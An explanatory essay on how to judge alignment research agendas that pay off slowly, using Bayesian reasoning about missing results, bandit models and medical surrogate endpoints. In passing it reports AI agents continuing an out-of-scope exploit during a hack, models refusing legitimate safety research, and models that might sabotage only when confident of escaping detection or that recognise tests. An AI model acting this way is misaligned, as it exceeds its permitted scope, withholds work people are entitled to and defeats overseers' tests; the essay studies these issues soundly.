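# Judging alignment research agendas that may take years to pay off

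## Why is it hard to tell whether a long-term alignment agenda is working?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check what it is doing. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers company procedures, technical standards and law. In one example of failure from 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that one agent wrote that the exploit was outside its intended scope, then carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same.

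Most alignment work belongs to a research agenda, which is a sustained line of work with a stated goal and an argument for how the work will achieve it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes the field agenda by agenda and gives rough headcounts for some of them. It puts the number of people adjusting the behaviour of today's models at over 500 (on a loose count), and the number removing dangerous knowledge from them at between 10 and 50. Some of this work can be judged quickly. For example, researchers can test whether a new training method makes the next model refuse more dangerous requests. A long-horizon agenda is one whose supporters expect its main benefit only after several years.

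Four agendas fit that description, at least in their more ambitious versions. Agent foundations researchers try to work out in theory how a very capable AI system would reason, make choices and hold goals. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. In debate, two AI systems argue over a claim too complicated for a human judge to assess as a whole, and the judge rules on the single step where they disagree. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate from a network's internal structure how often it would do something catastrophic, instead of running it on random inputs and counting.

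ARC's estimation work shows how far present results can be from the eventual goal. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP is a simple kind of neural network) reports estimates that significantly beat random sampling, but on wide, untrained networks with random weights. The researchers say they are "a long way" from training the strongest models with such methods. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director that year, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

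The outcome is the late result that matters. For a cancer drug, that might be the patient's survival. For an alignment agenda, it is a highly capable AI system that is actually safe. An indicator is anything people can observe early and use to judge whether the outcome will happen. Examples include ARC's win over sampling on untrained networks, a benchmark score, a proof, or a drop in how often a model misbehaves.

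### Nobody can safely observe the outcome in advance

A car maker can learn how a car behaves in a crash by crashing one. The equivalent test for a dangerous AI system would be to give it real power and see whether it misuses that power. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that researchers cannot ethically test to failure when the failure could be irreversible and civilisation-wide. They need evidence of absence, meaning good grounds for believing that an unacceptable failure will not happen. By that standard, when a system scores 99.9% on a safety test, the remaining 0.1% matters most. Commercial aviation has a similar design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But alignment researchers have no accident statistics and no settled list of the ways a system can fail, so Navaie treats the aviation figure as an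 analogy and does not set a number for AI.

Researchers can use simulations to study what a model might do if it had a real opportunity to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The researchers found no sabotage of safety research, although two of the models often refused to help with safety research that they called inappropriate or concerning. The researchers add that they might have missed a model that was inclined to sabotage, since it might act only when highly confident of escaping detection, or wait for some other trigger. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes the result harder to interpret. The test therefore gives some evidence about these four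 models in these scenarios, but less about what a more cautious model would do with a real opportunity.

Rarity causes trouble even when a model hides nothing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contains a toy example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

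$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18},$$

and a tester who draws inputs at random would need roughly $10^{18}$ of them to see a single case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately and multiply, with about $3 \times 10^{6}$ samples. A rate of $10^{-18}$ sounds negligible, but it holds only for the inputs the tester drew from. The same event could become much more common once the model meets different inputs in use. (ARC calls the example simplistic. The structure inside real networks is far more complicated, and finding it is the whole difficulty.)

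A long-term agenda is also hard to judge because the systems of most concern, those broadly smarter than the people overseeing them, do not exist yet. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, describes researchers as still working "on easy mode" for this reason. Hubinger (2025), also at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the work was easier because, as of November 2025, people could still read a transcript of what a model did and decide whether it was bad. Those judgments gave researchers ground truth, a correct answer against which to check and improve a method. Researchers can't rely on such judgments for a system smarter than its overseers, because its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to spot.

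Hubinger's forecasts show how unevenly evidence arrives. At the start of 2024, the threat that worried Hubinger least was that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. Hubinger put the chance of this at 5–10%, then lowered it to 1–5% after nearly two years of evidence from larger models had mostly settled the question. Hubinger had given the most weight, 20–25%, to the threat that developers would train models by trial and error on long-running real-world tasks, such as managing a business, and so reward the pursuit of resources and power. Hubinger had learned little about this threat over the same period because developers had not yet done much training of that kind.

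Experts can also disagree about whether roughly the same models are aligned. Hubinger considered most current language models "pretty well aligned". Christiano, writing in 2026, says modern systems are not aligned with human intent, and thinks evidence from the last few years makes it look more likely that penalising bad behaviour produces models that try harder to avoid the penalty. They may differ partly because they wrote at different times and mean different things by "aligned". But both think models that behave well under present conditions could still fail seriously later, and neither treats current behaviour as settling whether any agenda works.

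Großmann makes the more basic objection that there may be no such outcome to wait for. Human intentions conflict and change over time, and AI systems themselves change them, so no one can verify alignment once and then rely on it. Großmann also argues that harm alone can't establish misalignment, since an aligned system can cause an accident and a misaligned one can happen to do no damage. If so, even several years without harm after deployment wouldn't fully settle whether a system is aligned. The objection seems strongest against anyone who hopes to declare alignment solved for good. It applies less to judging a particular agenda, provided the judge says beforehand which systems the agenda is meant to make safe and whose intentions count. Großmann advises defining the target in advance instead of inferring it afterward from what went wrong.

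### Four ways of working without the outcome

Researchers can't study the systems they are worried about, so they study substitutes. Current technical work does this in four main ways, which overlap a good deal.

Most alignment research effort goes into improving today's models, in the hope that the methods will carry over to more capable ones. This includes training on human ratings of a model's answers, and much of interpretability. But a method can work on every model anyone has tried and still fail on a more capable one. Hubinger thinks interpretability may hold up better than tests of behaviour as models become more capable, because they will get better at acting aligned during a test, but it isn't clear that they will get better at not thinking about the fact that they are acting.

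A second group of researchers builds models with deliberate faults, called model organisms after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. They might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then see whether a detection method finds it. Because they created the fault, they can check whether the method is right, but they don't know how closely the fault resembles one that would arise on its own.

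Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The forum post *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* assumes that, for risks from future AI, "all tasks are proxy tasks", so researchers can only choose between better and worse stand-ins. Its author prefers studying faults deliberately put into models to studying the natural problems of current ones. For example, writing the first few words of a model's answer can get it to reveal something. This may work well now because current models don't check for the trick, but a later model could. A researcher who teaches a model about the trick before trying it might reach the opposite conclusion from one who uses an ordinary model, and the author would trust the first result more. A researcher replying to the post accepts that such a model can test one narrow prediction, but doubts that free exploration of an artificial model reveals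 anything general, and would rather use a real model wherever a good natural stand-in exists. Both positions look reasonable, and nobody can test them on the future systems themselves.

Control, the third approach, does not assume that the model is aligned. Researchers design monitoring and restrictions that let people get useful work, including safety research, out of a model that might be trying to sabotage them. It is unclear how capable a model can become before these measures fail, so Hubinger treats control as a second layer of defence that gives people more time.

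The remaining approach is to reason theoretically about what very capable systems will be like, as agent foundations does. This doesn't require access to such a system, but it is very hard for anyone, including the theorists, to be sure that the work has made useful progress.

Other approaches include hybrids and newer proposals, such as studying natural faults in today's models that seem to share a cause with those expected in future models. With all of them, someone has to judge whether what the researcher measures supports conclusions about the outcome.

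### Two errors, and what each costs

An evaluator, such as a funder or research lead, can misjudge whether an agenda is working by trusting an indicator that improves while the outcome does not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, defines a proxy as an observed score that supports an inference about a broader target, and proxy–target divergence as the proxy improving while an independent measurement of the target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. Identifying divergence therefore requires an independent measurement of the target as well as the proxy score. In alignment, evaluators usually lack that measurement, at least for the systems that matter most, so they can't tell from a rising score alone whether the proxy and target have diverged.

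Outside checks would help, but they seem to be scarce. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The study is very small and had only one coder, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check has an upper limit of about 28%, so the practice is unlikely to be common.

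If trust in a score is misplaced, money and researchers may simply go to the agendas that score well. At worst, a developer deploys a system that everyone wrongly believes is safe. In most sciences the next experiment exposes such a mistake, but in alignment it may take a catastrophe to expose it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns of this danger when safety assessments rest on AI-generated research.

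The opposite error is to abandon a sound agenda because an early result that might have appeared by a given date did not. An agenda aimed at systems that humans cannot review will tend to produce few early results while no such systems exist, so it will look worse than it is beside work on current models, which always has results to report. Even sympathetic observers tend to favour work that is easy to see. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work that is hard to identify from the published record, but concedes that it mostly captured work that could already be written up as a paper.

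Christiano has estimated how much harm this second error could do. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody can get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. Developers would then need a different approach, and slowing down would probably gain them months or years, not decades. People would be busy with immediate threats, so a line of work that funders had dropped years before would be hard to restart in time. Christiano reckons that ARC's work over the next few years lowers the overall risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are one person's guesses, made by the head of ARC in a post that also advertises jobs there. But even if the exact figures are wrong, a project that will probably fail can be worth keeping if it is one of the few that would still help after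 the main methods had stopped working.

The loss from closing an agenda that would have worked is much harder to see than the loss from deploying an unsafe system. People may find out that a deployed system is unsafe, though possibly too late, but the results of a closed agenda never appear. This could easily make evaluators too quick to close agendas, but it doesn't justify keeping every agenda open. An unsound agenda can show as few early results as a sound one, and the people working on it could be doing something else.

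An evaluator who insists on strong results from today's models will drop some agendas that needed more time, but one who accepts a good argument in place of results may support a mistaken agenda for a decade. An agenda can be easier to judge if its failure would show early. Christiano describes ARC's current work as a specific and falsifiable technical bet. He thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, even though success would take longer. If he is right, a year without results from ARC would be much more informative than a year without results from a programme whose researchers expected none by then.

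## When is a lack of results evidence of failure?

A lack of results counts against an agenda only if a working agenda would probably have produced a result by now and a failing one would not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, shows how much it counts. Let $p$ be the probability that the agenda works, judged before the wait begins. Let $s$ be the chance that a working agenda would have produced an early result by a given date, and $f$ the chance that a failing agenda would have produced one that looked just as good, perhaps with a method that works only on today's models. If the date passes in silence, the probability that the agenda works becomes

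$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The chance that an agenda works, given that it has produced no results yet, is a fraction. Its numerator is the chance that the agenda works and has no results yet. Its denominator is that chance plus the chance that the agenda fails and has no results yet.

Suppose an agenda has a prior probability $p = 0.2$ of working, and an agenda that doesn't work has a probability $f = 0.02$ of producing an early result anyway. If a working agenda had only a 10% chance of an early result, seeing none would lower the probability that the agenda works to $0.18/(0.18 + 0.784)$, or about 0.19, so the evaluator would have learned almost nothing. If a working agenda had an 80% chance, the probability would fall to $0.04/(0.04 + 0.784)$, or about 0.05.

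Silence multiplies the prior odds that an agenda works by the likelihood ratio $(1-s)/(1-f)$, which is the probability of silence if the agenda works divided by the probability of silence if it fails. The ratio is 0.92 in the slow case and 0.20 in the fast one. When $s$ and $f$ are equal, the ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence either way. Silence also counts less against an agenda when $f$ is high. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.5$, the probability that the agenda works falls to 0.09 instead of 0.05. But an evaluator who believes that failing agendas produce impressive results this often should also be less impressed when a result appears.

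People sometimes defend a project that has produced no results with the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the motto is false under fairly weak conditions: the observer is not already certain, has looked, and was looking for something more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given everything else the observer knows. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited. Stephens adds that the argument doesn't establish how strong the evidence is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by Econlib, points out that fossils form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never existed.

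Yudkowsky also points out that the prior must be a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. In the slow case above, an early result would have raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.56, but the evaluator had only a 3.6% chance of seeing one. The other 96.4% of the time, no result appears and the probability falls by a little over one percentage point. So a supporter who says that results would vindicate the agenda must also count their absence as at least slight evidence against it.

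### Adding time

The chance $s$ grows as the wait gets longer. A simple way to model this is to assume that a working agenda produces breakthroughs at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year and a failing one never does. The chance that a working agenda is still silent after $t$ years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, and

$$P(\text{works} \mid t \text{ silent years}) = \frac{p e^{-\lambda t}}{p e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - p}.$$

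If the expected wait for a breakthrough, $1/\lambda$, is ten years, then three years without one lower a prior of 0.2 that the agenda can work to about 0.16. If the expected wait is two years, the same three years lower it to about 0.05. Each year without a breakthrough reduces the odds by a constant fraction, roughly 10% in the first case and 39% in the second.

The constant rate is convenient but not very realistic, because many agendas need groundwork before a breakthrough is possible. A lack of results during that period is not evidence of failure. If the agenda with the two-year wait first needs two years of groundwork, only the third year counts and the probability is still about 0.13. An evaluator might use the waiting times of past research programmes to choose a better curve.

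### Hope for the next step can rise while hope for the project falls

Researchers who have ruled out one approach after another may feel that they are getting close. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, show that they can be right even as the whole project becomes less likely to succeed. Suppose a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* calculates the odds by putting the missing 20% into two imaginary locked drawers, so that the letter has ten equally likely places to be. After $n$ empty drawers, $10-n$ places remain, and the searcher can open $8-n$ of them. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore $(8-n)/(10-n)$, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is $1/(10-n)$.

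| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Falk and colleagues call these two changing probabilities the long-term and short-term hope functions. They gave 61 students in Massachusetts problems about the desk and about a late-night bus that might have stopped running, a case with the same mathematical structure. Thirty-five students correctly showed the long-term chance falling, 27 correctly showed the short-term chance rising, only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers.

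About two thirds of the answers held constant a probability that should have changed. Some students left the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others left the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the desk's chance for every empty drawer, which gives 10% for the desk after seven empty drawers when the right answer is 33%. Someone judging a research agenda could make either mistake. The first would keep them from ever losing faith in the agenda, and the second would make them lose faith much too fast. Falk and colleagues suspect that some students overapplied the lesson that past coin flips don't affect later ones, and so thought they should ignore the empty drawers.

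Students did better when the researchers drew the locked drawers into the problem. Of 54 new students, 18 solved it, but none of those 18 then solved the bus problem. This is a bit discouraging for anyone who hopes evaluators will update correctly by instinct, since waiting for an agenda to produce something seems more like waiting for a bus than searching drawers.

The short-term chance rises only because the searcher never reopens an empty drawer. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers have been checked and picks at random from all eight each time. After seven failures, this searcher's chance of success on the next try has fallen from 0.10 to about 0.08. A research team that keeps trying variations of one idea, without learning which are hopeless, is in much the same position.

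### When should a rational experimenter give up?

Economists have studied this less hopeful case as an exponential bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In the model by Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, which economists usually cite in its 2005 version, a player chooses between a safe machine with a known income $a$ and a risky one that may be good or bad. A bad machine never pays. A good one pays nothing until a breakthrough, which arrives at rate $\lambda$, and is worth an average income of $g$ while in use. One breakthrough proves the machine good. Without one, the player's belief $p$ falls at the rate

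$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda p(1-p),$$

which is the three-year calculation above in continuous form. The player should switch to the safe machine for good once the belief reaches

$$p^* = \frac{\mu a}{(\mu + 1)(g - a) + \mu a}, \qquad \mu = \frac{r}{\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the player discounts future income.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a good risky project is worth ten times the safe one, the discount rate is 5%, and a good project's first result takes ten years on average. A player who starts with a 0.2 belief that the project is good, and cares only about immediate expected income, would stop when that belief falls to $a/g = 0.1$, after about eight years without results. The formula gives a lower stopping belief of about 0.036, reached after about 19 years, because continuing might reveal that the project is good. If the expected wait is only two years, the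 stopping belief falls to 0.01, but the player reaches it after little more than six years.

Following even this optimal rule means abandoning some good projects. In the ten-year example, about 15% of good projects would still have produced no results after 19 years. So a decision to close an agenda isn't necessarily unreasonable just because the agenda later turns out to have been sound.

Cripps and colleagues mainly study what happens when several players can see each other's results. Experimenting uses the resources of the player who does it, but everyone gets the information, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. Five cooperating labs with the numbers above should continue until the shared belief falls to 0.01, which takes a total of about 32 lab-years without a result. But if each lab looks after its own interests and all follow the same strategy, their combined work slows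 so much towards the end that it never quite reaches the 19 lab-years a single lab would have done alone. The extra work by cooperating labs would reduce the share of good projects they miss from 15% to about 4%.

Real researchers also want credit and enjoy their work, so they probably free-ride less than these players do. The bigger difference for alignment is that a breakthrough in the model removes all doubt, while early results are unlikely to prove that an agenda will work on systems that don't exist yet.

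### When silence is reassuring

But a lack of news is encouraging if any news would be bad. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies users who are trying to find out how often a new technology fails. Its example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery. Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after people suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787. In the simplest version, a good machine never fails, so one breakdown proves the machine is bad, and every period without one makes the users more confident. Once they have started, they keep going unless something breaks. Having other users around also makes each one willing to experiment at a level of pessimism that would stop it if it were alone. This does not happen when the only possible news is a conclusive breakthrough.

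Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, put both kinds of news into one equation. If a good project has breakthroughs at rate $\lambda_G$ and a bad one has breakdowns at rate $\lambda_B$, then for one player working full time the belief during silence changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -(\lambda_G - \lambda_B)\,p(1-p).$$

A period without results is evidence against a research bet if a sound bet was more likely to have succeeded by then than an unsound one was to have visibly failed. If visible failure was more likely, the lack of results is evidence in the bet's favor. Christiano thinks ARC's current technical bet could fail visibly well before it could succeed. Suppose an unsound bet has a 40% chance of failing visibly within a year, and a sound one has a 10% chance of a decisive success in the same period. A year with neither should multiply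 the odds that the bet is sound by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. An evaluator who considered only that ARC had announced no success would wrongly count the year against the bet. This assumes that the researchers had looked for the failure and would have reported it.

A similar calculation applies to safety tests. In one model in *Balanced Social Learning* (2026), a bad option produces bad news with a fixed probability each time someone chooses it, and a good option never does. Each uneventful trial therefore multiplies the odds that the option is good by the same factor. If an unsafe AI model would fail any given test with probability 0.1, a hundred clean tests multiply the odds that it is safe by more than 37,000. If it would fail only one test in a thousand, they multiply the odds by about 1.1. A model that waits for a real opportunity before misbehaving could fail tests even less often, and a long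 clean record would then be very weak evidence that it is safe.

### A search that never stops

In the bandit model, the experiment always ends after long enough without success. Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, reach the opposite conclusion in a different model. Their researcher has infinitely many projects to choose from. With probability $p$, exactly one of them leads to the innovation, and otherwise none does. The researcher can examine any number of projects in each period, but their costs rise without limit, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones and it is never worth examining them all. Benkert and Letina prove that if this search is worth starting, it is never optimal to stop before success, so the search goes on forever if no project leads to the innovation.

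For the proof, suppose the researcher plans to stop after some final round. In that round, the researcher should keep adding projects until the last one is only just worth its cost. If the round fails, every unexamined project becomes a little more likely to be the right one, as the next drawer in the desk did. A project that costs only slightly more than the last one is now worth examining, so the plan to stop was a mistake.

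Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders should be cautious about recommending that a team give up, because what looks like stubbornness may be a rational response to earlier failures. They also say that the intensity of the search falls towards zero, which qualifies the result. Suppose the projects are numbered from 0 to 1 in order of cost, the prize is worth 100, $p$ is 0.2, and examining projects around point $j$ costs $10/(1-j)$ per unit. A researcher with only one round would examine the cheapest 50%. One who could continue forever would approach 56% but never pass it. In this example, searching forever is optimal but justifies only a limited budget.

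Whether a failure makes an agenda's next attempt more or less promising depends on what the failure rules out. If a team has a list of distinct approaches and can tell when one won't work, each failure makes the remaining ones more promising. If it is testing a single idea that either works or doesn't, each failure counts against everything it might try next. Most agendas are probably a mixture. Supporters might be tempted to describe theirs as a long list, since outsiders will often find it hard to check whether the approaches are really different or whether anyone has properly ruled them out.

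### Where does the estimate of $s$ come from?

All these calculations need an estimate of $s$, which depends on how soon a working agenda would produce something. The people best placed to estimate it are usually the agenda's supporters. They have a reason to overstate $s$ when they apply for money, because a high value implies early results. If the results don't come, they have a reason to understate it, because a low value makes the lack of results weaker evidence against the agenda. If a team claims 0.8 at the start and 0.1 after the date has passed, the final probability in the opening example rises from 0.05 to 0.19 without any new evidence about whether the agenda works.

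Still, it can be right to revise $s$. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, crews on two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues later mapped the probable location of the wreck for the French investigators, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They estimated that the sensors had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. After allowing for the possibility that the two beacons had failed together, they put the overall chance of detection at 0.77, so they multiplied the weight of every location the ships had covered by 0.23.

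The wreck was in the area the ships had covered. The team had doubts about the beacons, so it drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. This map gave the true location a high probability. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of looking. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it produced no signal. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed the earlier search ruled out that area.

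By the team's own figures, there was about a 0.16 chance that both beacons were dead, which accounts for roughly 70% of the 0.23 chance of hearing nothing from a wreck within range. This limited what more listening could have shown, because no number of extra passes would have detected a dead beacon. Alignment research may have a similar limit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that even a sound agenda can't show anything convincing until much more capable models exist. Then a lack of convincing results before that point, no matter how long it lasts, can't lower a 0.2 prior that the agenda is sound below about 0.07.

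Supporters of an agenda can explain away a lack of results afterwards by saying it needed more time, just as searchers who hear nothing from a wreck can say its beacon had failed. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together than to present two separate maps. An evaluator can likewise estimate an agenda's probability of success and its expected wait together. Suppose an agenda starts with a 0.2 probability of working, and that if it works, the average wait for results is equally likely to be two years or ten. After three years without results, the probability that it works falls to about 0.11, and the chance that it is the slow kind, if it works, rises from 50% to 77%. Supporters can then reasonably say that the agenda looks slower than they had thought,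 but they also have to accept a lower probability of success. Switching entirely to the ten-year figure after the fact would give a probability of 0.16, which is too high.

A lack of results is also weak evidence of failure if little work was done. Stephens gives the example of a drug that no one has checked for harmful side effects, where the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it is safe. In the bandit model, the player's belief about the risky machine doesn't change while they use the safe one. If an agenda with an expected wait of two years of full-time work gets a tenth of the planned effort for three years, the probability falls only to about 0.18, rather than the 0.05 it would reach with full effort. Research effort is therefore a better measure than elapsed time, but outsiders often can't see it. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model in which collaborators share the benefits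 of success but can't observe each other's effort. They gradually do less without ever abandoning the project, so it would look active to outsiders long after most of the work had stopped.

Outsiders may not find out when work has gone well. Stephens imagines staying at the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, so clean snow isn't evidence about whether there are bears. A company might similarly withhold alignment results for commercial or security reasons. *Structural proxies*, a forum post, observes that progress in agent foundations can be hard to recognise at all. An evaluator should therefore multiply the chance that a result exists by the chance that outsiders would see and recognise it. If a working agenda has an 80% chance of having produced something, but outsiders would learn of only a quarter of such results, $s$ is 0.2. Seeing no results then lowers the probability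 that the agenda works only from the prior of 0.2 to about 0.17.

When results are private, outsiders can learn something from what the researchers do. Hörner and Skrzypacz discuss a model in which players see each other's choices but not their results, and can't return once they have quit. A player who keeps going gives the others a reason for optimism, because bad private results would eventually have made that player leave. Staying is weaker evidence in a real research group, where people may stay for the salary or because they like their colleagues. A wave of departures by people who had seen the unpublished results would probably be more informative, unless they all had better offers elsewhere.

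## How do medicine and economics check that an early measure predicts a late outcome?

When an alignment agenda produces an early result, an evaluator has to decide how well that kind of result predicts the eventual outcome. Medical researchers have the same problem with new drugs. A trial that tests whether a cancer drug extends patients' lives can take a decade or more, so researchers prefer to measure something sooner, such as whether tumours shrink. Statisticians call an early measure used in place of a later outcome a surrogate.

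Even if patients who do better on an early measure also do better later, a treatment that improves the early measure may not improve the later outcome. In breast cancer, some patients take drugs before surgery, and one early measure is whether the laboratory finds any invasive cancer left in the tissue removed. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with no invasive cancer left had relapses and other serious setbacks at less than half the rate of the rest. But when one treatment made more cancers disappear than another, its patients did not reliably stay well for longer. Differences between treatments on the early measure accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their differences on the later one.

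A simple explanation is that some cancers are easier to treat. Patients who have them are more likely to see the cancer disappear and also more likely to stay well, even if making it disappear doesn't itself help them stay well. A doctor can still use the measure to judge which patients will probably do well, but a regulator needs to know whether a drug that improves the measure will also improve the outcome.

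### Prentice's criteria

The first formal test came from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient receives, $S$ the early measure and $T$ the true outcome, and let $f$ stand for a probability distribution. Under Prentice's definition, $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if a valid test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on $S$ is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on $T$:

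$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

Checking directly whether an early measure predicts a late outcome would take many trials that had measured both. Statisticians therefore usually work with four conditions. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) write them as follows in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*.

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
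| The treatment affects the early measure | $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ |
| The treatment affects the outcome | $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ |
| The early measure helps predict the outcome | $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ |
| Given the early measure, the treatment adds no information about the outcome | $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ |

The condition in the bottom row is the hardest to meet. It requires that two patients with the same result on the early measure have the same prospects, whichever treatment they had. Suppose researchers use the complete disappearance of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. A drug that is toxic to the heart violates the condition because it changes the death rate by a route other than the tumour. So does a drug that is better at partly shrinking tumours, because a yes-or-no measure misses that benefit.

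Even defining a candidate measure can be hard. Prentice considers whether trials of breast cancer screening could count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are hardly ever fatal, but strict enough that women who reach that stage face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. These requirements conflict, because broadening the definition to meet the first makes the second harder to meet.

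A measure can also be a good surrogate for one comparison and useless for another. Blood pressure might work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates at all. He cited a large American heart disease trial in which participants improved their blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol relative to a control group, but the expected difference in deaths from coronary disease did not appear.

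The criteria are also hard to apply. They require a clear treatment effect on the outcome, but a researcher who has already shown that effect no longer needs a surrogate for that treatment. And a trial can't fully establish that the treatment adds no information about the outcome beyond what the surrogate provides, because a test that finds no significant remaining effect may have had too few patients to detect one.

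### How much of the effect goes through the marker?

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of a treatment's effect the early measure explains, instead of asking whether it explains everything. If $\beta$ is the effect of treatment on the outcome, and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the early measure, the proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

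If a drug adds ten months of life overall but only two months among patients with the same marker result, the proportion explained is 0.8. Prentice's condition requires a proportion of 1.

But this "proportion" can take any value. Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. The treatment's effect on survival was 0.149 on a logarithmic scale. After adjustment for time to progression, it was −0.051, so the proportion explained was 134%. In a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, an eye disease, the estimate was 61%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −19% to 141%.

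Because the ratio divides by the treatment effect $\beta$, a slight change in $\beta$ can move the ratio a long way when the effect is small or poorly measured. This is a serious weakness in practice, because researchers most want a surrogate when they don't yet have a precise estimate of the effect on the outcome.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues replaced the proportion with two separate measurements. The first is how closely the early measure and the outcome are associated among patients, after adjusting for the treatment and the trial. The second is whether, across trials, treatments with larger effects on the early measure also have larger effects on the outcome. Each gives an $R^2$ from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect prediction).

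For the trial-level figure, the statistician estimates two numbers in every trial $i$: the treatment's effect on the early measure, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the outcome, $\beta_i$. The next step is to fit a line through those pairs,

$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + \text{error}_i,$$

and the trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line accounts for. (The full version also uses the average level of the early measure in each trial.) Because each $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ comes from a comparison of randomised groups, easy-to-treat patients can't create the association by themselves.

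As an invented example, suppose that six trials have each compared a newer drug with an older one.

| Trial | Extra improvement in the marker (points) | Extra survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 5 |

If a drug improves the marker by $\alpha$ points, the best-fitting line predicts $-0.8 + 0.94\alpha$ months of extra survival. The trial-level $R^2$ is 0.89, so the marker looks like a very good predictor. The line crosses zero at 0.85 points, which might suggest that any drug that improves the marker by more than that will extend life.

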